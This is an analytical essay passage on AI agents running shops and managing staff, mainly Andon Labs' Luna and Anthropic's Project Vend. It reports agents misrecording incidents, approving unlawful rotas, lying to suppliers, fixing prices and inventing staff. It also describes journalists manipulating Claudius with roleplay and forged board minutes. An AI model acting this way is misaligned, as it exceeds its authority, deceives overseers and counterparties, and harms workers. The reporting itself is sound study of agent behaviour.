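Two workers have described what Luna's supervision is like. In April, Johnson told NBC that he knew an AI was watching but "it's not that bad, at least not yet". In August, a part-time worker who had been at the shop from the start called Luna "a damn near non-entity" in an interview for Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026). Neither man was talking about phones, but staff would be unlikely to describe a manager who policed their phones this way. The rule that struck Petersson as dystopian quite possibly never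 affected anyone's working day.

### The attendance policy

The attendance policy is better documented. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that summarised a report by The Decoder, Luna wrote the policy into the employee handbook six days before it hired anyone. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days brought a formal warning, and further lateness brought dismissal. News Anyway dates the policy to after the shop opened. The order affects how much notice staff had, because they could have read an existing rule on their first day but would have had to be told about a later one.

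The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift, even if all six punctual shifts came first. If the first three late arrivals fell within 30 days and counted as unexcused, then under the policy Luna should have issued a formal warning by that point, with at least 14 shifts still to go.

The policy's effect depends largely on the word "unexcused", because Luna was the one receiving the excuses. If a manager sends a late worker a friendly reply saying it doesn't matter, the worker can reasonably think the lateness is excused. Each such reply arguably takes one late arrival out of the count, so if the manager always replies this way, the count will never reach three. Luna could therefore have made the policy useless by making exceptions, without deciding to drop it.

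Luna's records were also incomplete. TechFeed reports that Luna formally logged only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the rest pass. The shop opened 68 minutes late on one shift when the worker was alone. The worker also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. Poor records can't be the whole explanation, though, because six logged late arrivals were twice the number needed for a warning, if they fell close enough together.

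Luna had also lost track of the handbook. The attendance policy it had written was still in its memory, and Luna found it when Andon Labs later told it to search for one. But a message from a worker who is running late doesn't mention a handbook, and nothing else had prompted Luna to look for one. A human manager might also forget the exact terms of such a policy, but would probably remember having written it.

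News Anyway reports that Andon Labs has a monitoring system that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its initial instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule. The system would not have alerted the company when Luna stopped applying the attendance policy unless that policy was also in those instructions.

### The dismissal, step by step

Andon Labs announced the dismissal on 14 August 2026 in a post titled "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire". News Anyway places an incident in July after the dismissal, so the worker may have left some weeks before the announcement. The reports that followed, taken together, give this sequence:

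1. A member of Andon Labs' staff told Luna to search its memory for existing attendance policies.
2. The staff member asked Luna to assess whether the worker was still a good fit.
3. Luna recommended a formal warning.
4. The staff member told Luna that the worker had already received warnings, and prompted it further.
5. Luna recommended "parting ways" with the worker and advised that this should happen in a conversation, which meant that a human would have to do it.
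6. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The third and fourth steps come mainly from Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, which doesn't specify when the staff member mentioned the warnings. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* also reports that Luna recommended a warning before it recommended dismissal. The Next Web omits the warning and has Luna go straight from finding the policy to recommending that the worker leave, which makes the dismissal look more like Luna's own idea than it was.

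How much the humans steered the result depends on what was in the further prompting. LobsterBlog, a commentator's blog that draws on a report in TIME, claims that Luna agreed to the dismissal only after the manager had made clear that this was the desired outcome. If so, Luna's own judgment played almost no part in the decision.

But the handbook supports a more favourable reading. Under Luna's policy, the penalty was a formal warning for a worker with no previous warning and dismissal for a worker who had already had one. Luna's first recommendation was therefore correct if it knew of no earlier warnings, and its second was correct once it had heard about them. An agent that applied the policy to the facts it had would have given the same two answers as one that was trying to please its manager. To tell them apart, someone would have to rerun the conversation twice, once with only the information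 about earlier warnings and once with only the hint of what the manager wanted.

It also matters whether those warnings happened. The Next Web and Ynetnews write that Luna had given escalating warnings and arranged extra training for months. This is hard to reconcile with TechFeed's account, in which Luna let most of the late arrivals pass, and with Ynetnews' own statement that the handbook had disappeared from Luna's working memory. Perhaps Luna had sent reminders that fell short of formal warnings, or people at Andon Labs had spoken to the worker themselves. Luna may also have issued formal warnings and then forgotten them along with the policy. It seems unlikely that Luna had a record of formal warnings in front of it when it made its first recommendation, since it would then have had little reason to propose another warning, and nobody would have needed to tell it about the earlier ones.

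The sources also disagree about which model Luna used, though this is easier to resolve. The Next Web says that Luna is built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it was using when the shop opened in April. Andon Labs' social media announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, says that Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the decision. News Anyway says it was running Claude Fable 5 in July. Andon Labs should know which model it was running, and the most likely explanation is that it changed models more than once and The Next Web gave the original one. Test results for Sonnet 4.6 are therefore a poor guide to the agent that recommended the dismissal.

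The human review was a limited check because Andon Labs had itself raised the matter and supplied the information about earlier warnings before reviewing the recommendation. Petersson told Business Insider that the company would have stepped in if Luna had made an illegal or unethical decision. Such a review can stop an outrageous dismissal, but the reviewers were unlikely to object to a result that their own questions had led to. An independent check would have needed someone who had not taken part in the conversation and who also heard from the worker.

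Andon Labs has been fairly open about its role. According to Pirate Wires, it wrote that Luna "needed a nudge from us" to reach a decision. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company's post, which called the dismissal "a single event" and the first of its kind as far as the company knew.

### The same case on seven models

Because a single dismissal could have been specific to Luna, Andon Labs replayed the scenario on seven leading models. It said that "most models would have done the same".

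"Most" of seven could mean four or six. More importantly, the replay tested the decision to dismiss, which Luna managed once someone had asked. If the models received the staff member's prompts along with the facts, their answers show what a model recommends when a manager asks whether a worker with this record is still a good fit. Luna failed earlier, in the weeks when nobody asked. To test for that failure, an experimenter would have to give each model the messages from all 23 shifts one at a time, among its other work, and see on which shift, if any, it issued the warning.

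The models' agreement is also weak evidence that the decision was right. Developers train these models on similar text and in similar ways, so seven models can share a mistake much more easily than seven managers who learned the job in different shops.

### How lenient the agents were

Andon Labs found that its AI bosses had excused 27 late arrivals. LobsterBlog says that Luna replied "no worries" all 27 times, but TechFeed reports that it said nothing about 11 of the dismissed worker's late arrivals, so the phrase probably describes Luna's tone better than its exact replies. If the 27 include the dismissed worker's 17, other people account for the remaining ten, and Luna wasn't favouring one person.

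In the July incident, a worker told Luna that they would be half an hour late, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Customers who came during that time found it closed. Luna had replied "no stress, get here safe", which was reasonable for a half-hour delay. But it then logged the event as "no issue", so anyone who checked the log later would find nothing wrong. A manager can forgive a late opening and still record it accurately.

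Andon Labs also reported that its agents approved every request for leave. This doesn't necessarily show that they were unusually generous, because a shop with two or three workers gets few requests, and a sensible human manager might approve nearly all of them. The finding would be more informative if some requests had clearly deserved refusal, for instance because they left nobody to open the shop.

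The company's account also describes inconsiderate behavior unrelated to leniency. An agent posted a salary publicly, and workers received messages at night. The night messages probably happened because an agent doesn't get tired and can work at any hour. The early Sunday appointment that Luna made for an Andon Labs employee shows the same disregard for other people's time. Posting the salary was more serious because it can't be undone once colleagues have seen the figure, while a worker can ignore a message until morning.

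In Stockholm, Mona approved working days that the law did not allow. This could harm the staff, and their willingness would be no defence, because limits on working time exist partly to protect workers who may agree to hours that are bad for them. Mona also very probably exceeded its authority. Permission to draw up a rota doesn't normally cover an unlawful one, and Petersson has said that Andon Labs would step in over illegal decisions. Luna, by contrast, took no action on its attendance policy, although its mandate called for it.

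### Agreeableness or forgetting?

The leniency may have arisen because training has made the models too agreeable to discipline anyone, or because Luna had forgotten that the rule existed.

LobsterBlog argues for agreeableness. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer friendly, accommodating answers. A model trained this way might have difficulty refusing a request or criticising someone, even when its job requires it.

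A related experiment supports this explanation. In the second phase of their vending-machine trial, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI "CEO" named Seymour Cash in charge of the agent that ran the shop, partly to stop it from giving discounts indiscriminately. Anthropic reports that discounts fell by about 80%, and that Seymour denied over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Seymour is unlikely to have simply forgotten about controlling such generosity, since that was part of its job. The ratio is not conclusive, because some of the approvals may have been good decisions, such as refunds for faulty orders.

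Luna isn't always agreeable, however. It tightened the phone rule, rejected many applicants immediately and refused a reporter's request for a discount on a candle. The phone rule is the easiest of these to reconcile with the explanation that training made Luna agreeable. A strict reply to a late worker's message would disappoint the worker, but nobody is waiting for an answer when Luna edits a handbook. The applicants and the reporter had asked for something, though, and Luna turned them down. If the explanation is right, the effect of training must be uneven, and it may be stronger towards people Luna works with every day.

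The best evidence that Luna had forgotten the policy is that, after excusing the worker for months, it reread the handbook and recommended a formal warning. But Luna's manager had also asked whether the worker was still a good fit, which people rarely ask about someone they are happy with. An agreeable agent would have taken the hint and become stricter even if it had never found the handbook.

Forgetting also doesn't explain some of the other findings. Approving every leave request doesn't seem to involve a forgotten rule. If News Anyway has the order right, the July incident happened after Andon Labs had reminded Luna of the policy, and by then Luna was running on a different model, so it would have had to forget the handbook a second time. One late arrival would not have led to a warning under the policy, but that didn't justify logging a 91-minute delay as "no issue".

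A third cause lies between these two. Andon Labs' explanation, as TechFeed reports it, is that current agents follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting on their own initiative. Luna handled each late arrival as a separate message. Forgiving one late arrival is usually sensible, but an agent that isn't keeping count can't tell the seventeenth from the first. No single message showed the repeated lateness, so Luna never had the observation that, in the terms of the candle example, should have led to a sub-goal.

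Forgetting and the lack of a count together explain why the policy lapsed, but not why Luna was so kind. An agent that has forgotten its attendance policy could just as easily improvise a harsh response to a worker who opens the shop an hour late. Luna consistently improvised forgiving responses, as an agreeable agent would. So forgetting probably explains the missing warning, and agreeableness explains the tone and perhaps the leave.

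Forgetting and agreeableness call for different remedies. A simple program that counts late arrivals and shows Luna the policy after the third would deal with forgetting. If Luna still excused the worker after the reminder, with no manager hinting at what to do, agreeableness would be the better explanation, and a counter would not be enough. None of the reports describes such a trial.

### What the workers and the founders say

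The worker who spoke to Pirate Wires called it "the easiest job I've ever had". His colleague's dismissal had not unsettled him. He said the colleague had been unreliable and strange to work with, and he was more worried about Luna's failure to make money. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports a similar view from employees and Andon Labs, that the AI bosses are "kind, but sometimes dumb".

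His worry about money is reasonable. The shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV. Lateness is unlikely to be the main reason. If the rent of $7,500 a month comes out of that account, five months of it adds up to $37,500, nearly the whole fall. Still, often opening an hour late would hurt a shop that depends on passing customers.

These comments come from people who still worked at the shop. Neither Pirate Wires nor The Next Web quotes the worker who lost the job, who might describe the same months differently. For most of 23 shifts, the manager either said lateness was fine or didn't mention it, and then the company applied a policy that the manager itself had forgotten.

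This is a problem for Petersson's defence of the dismissal. He told Business Insider that it was warranted and that the shop had a clearly stated policy. But staff learn what a rule means partly from what happens when they break it. His defence is sound if other people at Andon Labs had given the worker proper warnings, but otherwise the worker had good reason to think the policy no longer applied. The disagreement about earlier warnings is therefore the most important one in the reports.

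Petersson also argues that the experiment does not show that AI managers are more ruthless than human ones, since a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. He is right about this case, and the leave requests also support his view. But a good human boss would also have given a warning sooner, perhaps after the third late arrival, when the worker still had time to change. Because Luna waited, the worker was paid for more months but may have had a worse chance of keeping the job.

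The comparison also gives little evidence of what would happen under a harsher owner. Luna became strict when a manager asked it to look at the worker's record again, and most of the seven models apparently reached the same conclusion. If agents tend to go along with whoever instructs them, their treatment of staff will depend on what that person wants. Andon Labs wanted to find out how an AI would manage people, and it gave its workers guaranteed pay. An employer that mainly wanted to cut its wage bill could prompt the same agent much earlier and more forcefully.

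The founders defend the experiment as a whole on different grounds. Petersson told NBC that they were "not claiming that this is amazing for the world" and that they wanted to provide information so that society could decide what to do with it. He thinks AI managers will otherwise arrive before anyone has had time to think about the consequences. Petr Lebedev, a customer, told NBC that he appreciated the attempt but wished the experiment didn't have to run. He said he wanted technology that helps people flourish rather than technology "that bosses them around".

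## Bargaining with customers and suppliers

An agent that lets a worker off for being late may also give in to a customer who wants a discount. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, an employee at the till says the most consistent thing customers do is barter with Luna. They can haggle at every sale because they have to speak to Luna to pay. The till doesn't technically need this, but Andon Labs wants people to experience buying from an AI.

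### What an agent needs in order to bargain

An agent that bargains for an owner needs to know the owner's *reservation price*, which is the lowest price the owner would accept when selling or the highest the owner would pay when buying. Owners rarely state one for every item, so the agent usually has to work it out.

Suppose the gift shop finally has its candles, which cost $10 each and carry a price tag of $28. A customer offers $18. The shop would make $8, but it might do better by waiting for somebody else. Say there is a 60% chance that another customer pays the full price this month, and that the shop will otherwise clear the candle for $8. If the shop waits, the candle is worth

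0.6 × $28 + 0.4 × $8 = $20.

The reservation price is $20, so the agent should turn down $18. If this customer would pay up to $24, any price between $20 and $24 leaves both sides better off than no sale, and they are bargaining over how to divide the $4 difference.

The calculation leaves out the $10 the shop paid, because that money is spent whether or not the candle sells. Once the street fair is over and the chance of a full-price sale has dropped to 5%, the same calculation gives $9, so the shop should accept slightly less than it paid. But if the shop would order a candle only for this customer, it can avoid the cost by not ordering, so it should never agree to less than the cost plus something for the extra work. The agent therefore needs to know both what an item costs and whether the shop has already paid for it.

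The agent also needs authority to commit the owner. If the owner allows discounts of up to 20%, the agent can go down to $22.40 without asking. A customer who will pay only $21 is still worth having, but the agent has to refer the offer to the owner, and the customer may leave while waiting. Economists have ways to calculate the best cap on discounts, and the law determines whether a deal beyond the cap binds the owner.

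Finally, the agent has to resist pressure, which means recognizing which remarks change the reservation price. An order for thirty candles changes it, because the shop might otherwise be left with some of them. A claim that everybody else got a discount doesn't, and neither does asking for the fifth time.

Luna has the authority to bargain but no obvious minimum price. It told Sherwood News that the margin on its goods has to cover the rent and running costs. Petersson told NBC News that Luna has "full financial autonomy" up to a cap of about $100,000, which limits its total spending but doesn't set the lowest price it can accept for a candle.

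### A sweatshirt and a candle

Petr Lebedev, the shop's first customer after its soft launch, got the sweatshirt, which was worth around $70. He had asked for a discount on a book in return for a possible video. On the official opening day later that week, the NBC News reporter asked for a similar discount on a candle, and Luna replied, "Sorry, no freebies, even for first-timers."

The sweatshirt was a gamble on publicity. NBC doesn't report what it cost the shop, but suppose it was $35 and the chance of a video was one in four. A video would then have to bring in $140 of extra profit for the shop to break even on average. A popular video might do that for a new shop. But Luna could have promised to hand over the sweatshirt once the video was published, so that the shop lost nothing if none appeared. It could also have given Lebedev the book discount he asked for, which would probably have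 been a smaller concession, since a discount can't exceed the book's price and few books cost $70.

Luna may have had good reasons to treat the two customers differently. Lebedev mentioned something he might do in return, while NBC describes the reporter only as asking for a discount. Luna's remark about first-timers reads like an answer to someone who wanted a welcome gift. Unlike a candle, a branded sweatshirt also advertises the shop whenever Lebedev wears it.

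But Luna presented its refusal as a general rule, and it had broken that rule a few days earlier for its first customer. If it wanted publicity, a reporter from a national news organisation was a better prospect than a man who might make a video, though NBC doesn't say whether Luna knew who was asking. The difference may also be chance, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same request differently each time. Or Luna might have refused because Andon Labs had told it in the meantime to stop giving things away.

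It is unclear which model made these decisions. Customers talk to Luna on a corded phone, and in April its voice ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which NBC describes as faster and cheaper than other voice models but more easily confused. If both customers bargained by phone, their stories are weak evidence about the Claude model that did Luna's written work.

Deciding between these explanations would require recordings of both conversations, Luna's instructions and notes each time, and any messages from Andon Labs in between. Even these wouldn't prove much, because two conversations differ in too many ways. A better test would replay the reporter's request twenty times as it was made and twenty times with the offer of a video added. If Luna nearly always refused the plain request and often accepted the one with a video, it was responding to the offer. If its answers to both were mixed,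 Lebedev was probably lucky. Since customers haggle so often, the shop's call records could also show whether people who offer something do better than people who only ask.

### Project Vend's first month

*Project Vend*, a June 2025 post by Anthropic, gives more detail on how an earlier shop dealt with its customers. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small fridge and some baskets of snacks in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who talked to it on Slack and immediately tried to make it misbehave. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so the trial reveals little about bargaining with real suppliers.

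Claudius often bargained without knowing its costs. An employee jokingly requested a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others soon wanted one too. The cubes were special orders, the one kind of sale where cost sets a firm minimum price, but Claudius quoted prices without doing any research and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. These sales caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

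Claudius was also easily talked into discounts. Employees persuaded it to give them numerous discount codes, and others then used those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted them. It gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also offered 25% off to all Anthropic employees, which lowered its prices for nearly every customer. If an item costs $8 and sells for $10, that discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. When an employee pointed out that Anthropic staff made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

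Anthropic speculates that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests. That fits the discounts, but Claudius also missed sales that a helpful assistant would have made. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink available online for $15, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It also sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. In these cases Claudius doesn't seem to have compared the price with the alternatives. An agent that never works out a reservation price is as likely to reject a very good offer as to accept a very bad one.

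### A supervisor and a checklist

Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up post, *Project Vend*, reports much better results. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item in stock, look up suppliers' prices in a web browser, keep records on customers and collect payment before ordering. The business also expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on.

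One change was the supervising agent, Seymour Cash. Under its rules, every financial decision needed its approval, and no price could have a margin under 50%. A 50% margin means charging twice the cost, so a cube that cost $40 could not sell for less than $80. This rule gave Claudius a crude reservation price, which it had previously lacked.

After Seymour took charge, discounts fell by 80% and the number of free items halved, but the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled. A refund gives up the whole price, so two refunds on a $10 item cost as much revenue as ten discounts of 20%. Anthropic doesn't give the dollar value of each kind of concession, so the fall in discounts can't show how much money Seymour saved, if any. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable in spite of Seymour, its chief executive.

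A checklist seems to have worked better. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its prompt required it to check both with its research tools before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic. Anthropic lists the checklist among its most effective changes but doesn't measure its effect separately.

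A checklist would plausibly help more than a supervisor because it supplies the missing information before Claudius commits, whereas Seymour, the supervisor, received requests from an agent that had already listened to the customer. Seymour also ran on the same model, so it was likely to find the same arguments persuasive. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts during the same months, and its employees grew tired of pressing for deals. To separate these causes, Anthropic would have had to run two otherwise identical shops, one with the supervisor and one with the checklist.

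A supervising agent also can't catch a problem that neither agent recognises. An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour called the idea brilliant and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions at the market price in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between that price and $0.65. If onions had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed $60. Seymour planned to get quotes from suppliers, but it proposed no fee for taking on this risk.

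The contract was also illegal, because a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Both agents had missed this, so the approval step gave no protection. Another employee pointed it out, and Seymour cancelled the plan and apologised for "the initial overreach". The word fits for the same reason it fits Mona's unlawful rota in Stockholm.

### The newsroom trial

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try both versions of Claudius. The first version kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. But Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking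 a company rule, which he had made up, and must stop charging. Claudius cut all its prices to zero.

Claudius also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in debt, though the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

The second version, which used the newer model and had Seymour in charge, rejected price cuts for a while. Long then forged a document to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also forged board minutes to show that the board had suspended Seymour's power of approval and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the documents on to Seymour, who eventually accepted them, and everything was free again.

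A customer who haggles wants the agent to sell below its reservation price, but Long used forged minutes to convince the agents that the owner had changed the price to zero. If the minutes had been real, giving away the stock would have been correct. A tougher negotiator would be no safer from this attack unless it also checked where its orders came from.

The companies suggested that Claudius had lost track of its goals because too much conversation had built up in its memory. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, added that the model had fewer safeguards than the version Anthropic offers to the public. The memory problem could explain why Claudius gave in after 140 messages. It is a less obvious explanation for why the forged minutes worked, because they would also have misled an agent with a perfect memory if it took documents at face value.

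Journalists who are trying to break a shop don't behave like ordinary customers, so the losses don't show what a normal business would lose. But agents have also made huge concessions in response to much simpler requests. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where people also tried to fool the agents every day. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" and offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent gave him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, which it then let him pay out of the credit.

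During the same happy hour, the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 for $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and ended up cancelling orders. Because it asked only after making the promises, the customers bore the consequences of its mistake.

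The agents in the report also gave discounts after being explicitly told not to. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether a plan was feasible helped counteract the stream of requests, but doesn't say by how much. The happy hour suggests that the agent could do the arithmetic when asked, but didn't do it before making an offer.

A later agent did better in at least one test. Lichtenberg reports that about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick Andon Labs' agent Vendo ahead of a conference the magazine was holding on June 1, 2026. One used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel stationery telling Vendo to treat a request as officially approved, and Vendo refused. This may be progress since the newsroom trial, but Vendo may have refused because of what the letter requested rather than the letter itself, since Petersson's comment on the refusal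 was about how hard it was to get illegal goods. Vendo also lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the event.

### Suppliers and rivals

There is much less evidence about how these agents bargain with real suppliers. NBC News reports that Luna haggled with Andon Market's suppliers but gives no prices or terms. It describes an email in which Luna asked an art vendor about bulk discounts and offered to "come by the studio". The offer was false, since Luna has no body, but there is no sign that Luna made it to get a better price.

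Andon Labs' simulations contain more deliberate deception. The benchmark described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model a vending machine business to run for a simulated year. The model sets prices, manages stock and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. The published score is the average of five runs. In another version, the Arena, several models run rival businesses.

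Claude models have repeatedly lied to suppliers in these simulations. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 telling a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, when none had. Claude Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers about exclusivity, according to an Andon Labs summary that Inc. quotes. Such lies can lower the price, which gives a model a reason to tell them. If a supplier asks $1.50 for a drink but would accept $1.30, a fictitious rival offer of $1.40 could bring the price down to $1.39, saving the owner 11 cents a bottle as long as the supplier never finds out.

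Some models also tried to control their competitors' prices. Fable 5 planned to make one competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate that competitor's prices. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 offered rival operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Nobody had told either model to become a wholesaler.

The most common offence was price-fixing, in which competitors agree not to undercut each other. Reece (2026), quoting a TechCrunch article, describes a contest between Opus 5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All three bought drinks at $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14.

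Undercutting is tempting because lowering the price by a cent can nearly triple a seller's profit. Suppose 300 customers always buy the cheapest drink. At $2.15, each of the three sellers gets 100 of them and makes 65 cents a bottle, or $65. At $2.14, Sol gets all 300 and makes 64 cents a bottle, or $192, until the others notice. The customers save a cent a bottle. A real owner would be left with an illegal proposal on record and competitors who no longer trust the shop.

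Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements across all runs, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts don't show which model was least reliable, because TechRepublic doesn't say how many agreements each one made. TechFeed reports that after breaking one agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 kept quiet about it for a week while both competitors undercut Kimi K3.

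Opus 5 also noticed that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against it, but later proposed similar arrangements anyway, such as dividing up products or setting minimum prices. This is more worrying than the onion contract, where the agents stopped once somebody told them about the law. Opus 5 already knew about the law, so telling it again might not help.

Unlike Claudius' discounts, the conduct in these simulations might make the owner richer. An owner who looked only at profits would have no reason to complain about an invented quote. But an instruction to make money doesn't normally authorise crimes, so real price-fixing would be overreach even if it were profitable. Lying to suppliers is less clear-cut because some owners bluff too, but few would want an agent to lie in writing and in their name without asking.

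The misconduct may also not have been necessary. Petersson told Sources that GPT-5.5 was "basically clean" and won its Arena round simply by charging less. On the other hand, Opus 4.6 finished its simulated year with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Claude World, a site for Claude users, took the results as a sign that Opus 4.6 negotiates well, though managing stock well could have produced the same lead.

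Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors, and had given up their other dishonest tactics. The model's better conduct may not be why it performed worse. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as much text for reasoning as Opus 4.7 did, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, which could have hurt its business even if it had cheated as much as before. The improvement in conduct didn't last. The next model, Fable 5, was the only one to initiate collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' internal simulations.

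It is less clear whether the models would behave this way in a real business. A model that thinks it is playing a game might lie to a supplier as a poker player bluffs, with no intention of lying in a real deal. Petersson responds, according to TechFeed, that nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a simulation from real work. He is right that this is uncertain, but that also means we can't assume the rates in the simulation apply to real shops. TechFeed notes that Anthropic's tests, published a few days before Andon Labs' results, found that Opus 5 deceived less often than Anthropic's other recent models. The two findings are compatible if Anthropic's tests involved less competition or a weaker incentive to make money.

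Andon Labs has mixed incentives here. According to Sources, it mainly earns money by testing models for the large AI companies before release. Alarming results help it sell these tests but could also annoy its customers. Petersson says Anthropic took the findings seriously and wanted to fix the problem.

### Agents on both sides

When agents negotiate with each other, a stronger model can get a better price for whoever it represents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real possessions. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each had $100 to spend and a Claude agent to trade for them. In an interview that usually took less than ten minutes, each person said what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices, including the least they would accept. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

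Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one run, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges of goods. Its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000.

The table shows how much difference Opus made. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

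| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so Opus's advantage was worth about 13% of that price to a seller and 12% to a buyer. Some differences were much larger. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The estimates use only completed sales, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising buyers.

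People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals just as fair as people with Opus did. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Someone who sells a bike for $38 normally never learns that another agent would have got $65, so an owner can't judge an agent's bargaining by whether the deals feel acceptable. They would need to compare prices for similar items.

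In Anthropic's Project Deal experiment, telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their items, but they had also asked for about $26 more, and their advantage was not statistically significant after accounting for the higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find that people's prompts affect how well their agents negotiate. It also cites Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), who reached similar conclusions to Project Deal about model size.

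The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered and were trading with colleagues. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its stronger model is worth having. Still, the random assignment makes this much better evidence about model strength than the comparison between the two phases of Project Vend, where the shop changed in many ways at once.

The agents in Project Deal also had a minimum price from the person they represented, which Claudius had lacked. This may partly explain why nobody reported a disaster like the tungsten cubes, although Anthropic doesn't say how often agents respected the minimum. A minimum price doesn't replace knowing what that person wants, though. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

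### Where shops and simulations agree

Agents seem to be more generous in real shops than in simulations. In Anthropic's office, Seymour tripled the number of refunds. TechRepublic reports that in the Arena, Opus 5 ignored complaints that deserved a refund and paid customers only $8.54 across six runs. Opus 4.6 had offered a simulated customer $3.50 and then changed its mind.

The newer models may pursue profit more strongly, but the customers also differed. An employee on Slack can complain again, invoke fairness and recruit colleagues, and the agent has to answer each message. If a simulated customer gives up after one email, the agent saves money by ignoring that email. TechRepublic makes a similar point about businesses, where an agent with a hard profit target may learn that complaints don't affect its results. Andon Labs could test these explanations by running the same model with persistent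 customers and with customers who give up.

In both settings, agents made things up when the truth would have been less convenient. Andon Labs reports that an agent running on a small OpenAI model at one of its real vending machines was asked whether its prices were fair. The agent claimed to have a four-person pricing team and named its members, none of whom existed. That claim reassures a customer, while a false quote from a distributor puts pressure on a supplier, but in both cases the agent supplied a detail that nobody had checked.

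The missing evidence about suppliers is probably already in Luna's mailbox. Andon Labs could check whether the mailbox contains each better offer that Luna described in emails to suppliers. If it does, Luna was bargaining honestly, at least in that respect; otherwise, the deception seen in the simulations has already occurred in a real shop.

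## How much discretion to delegate

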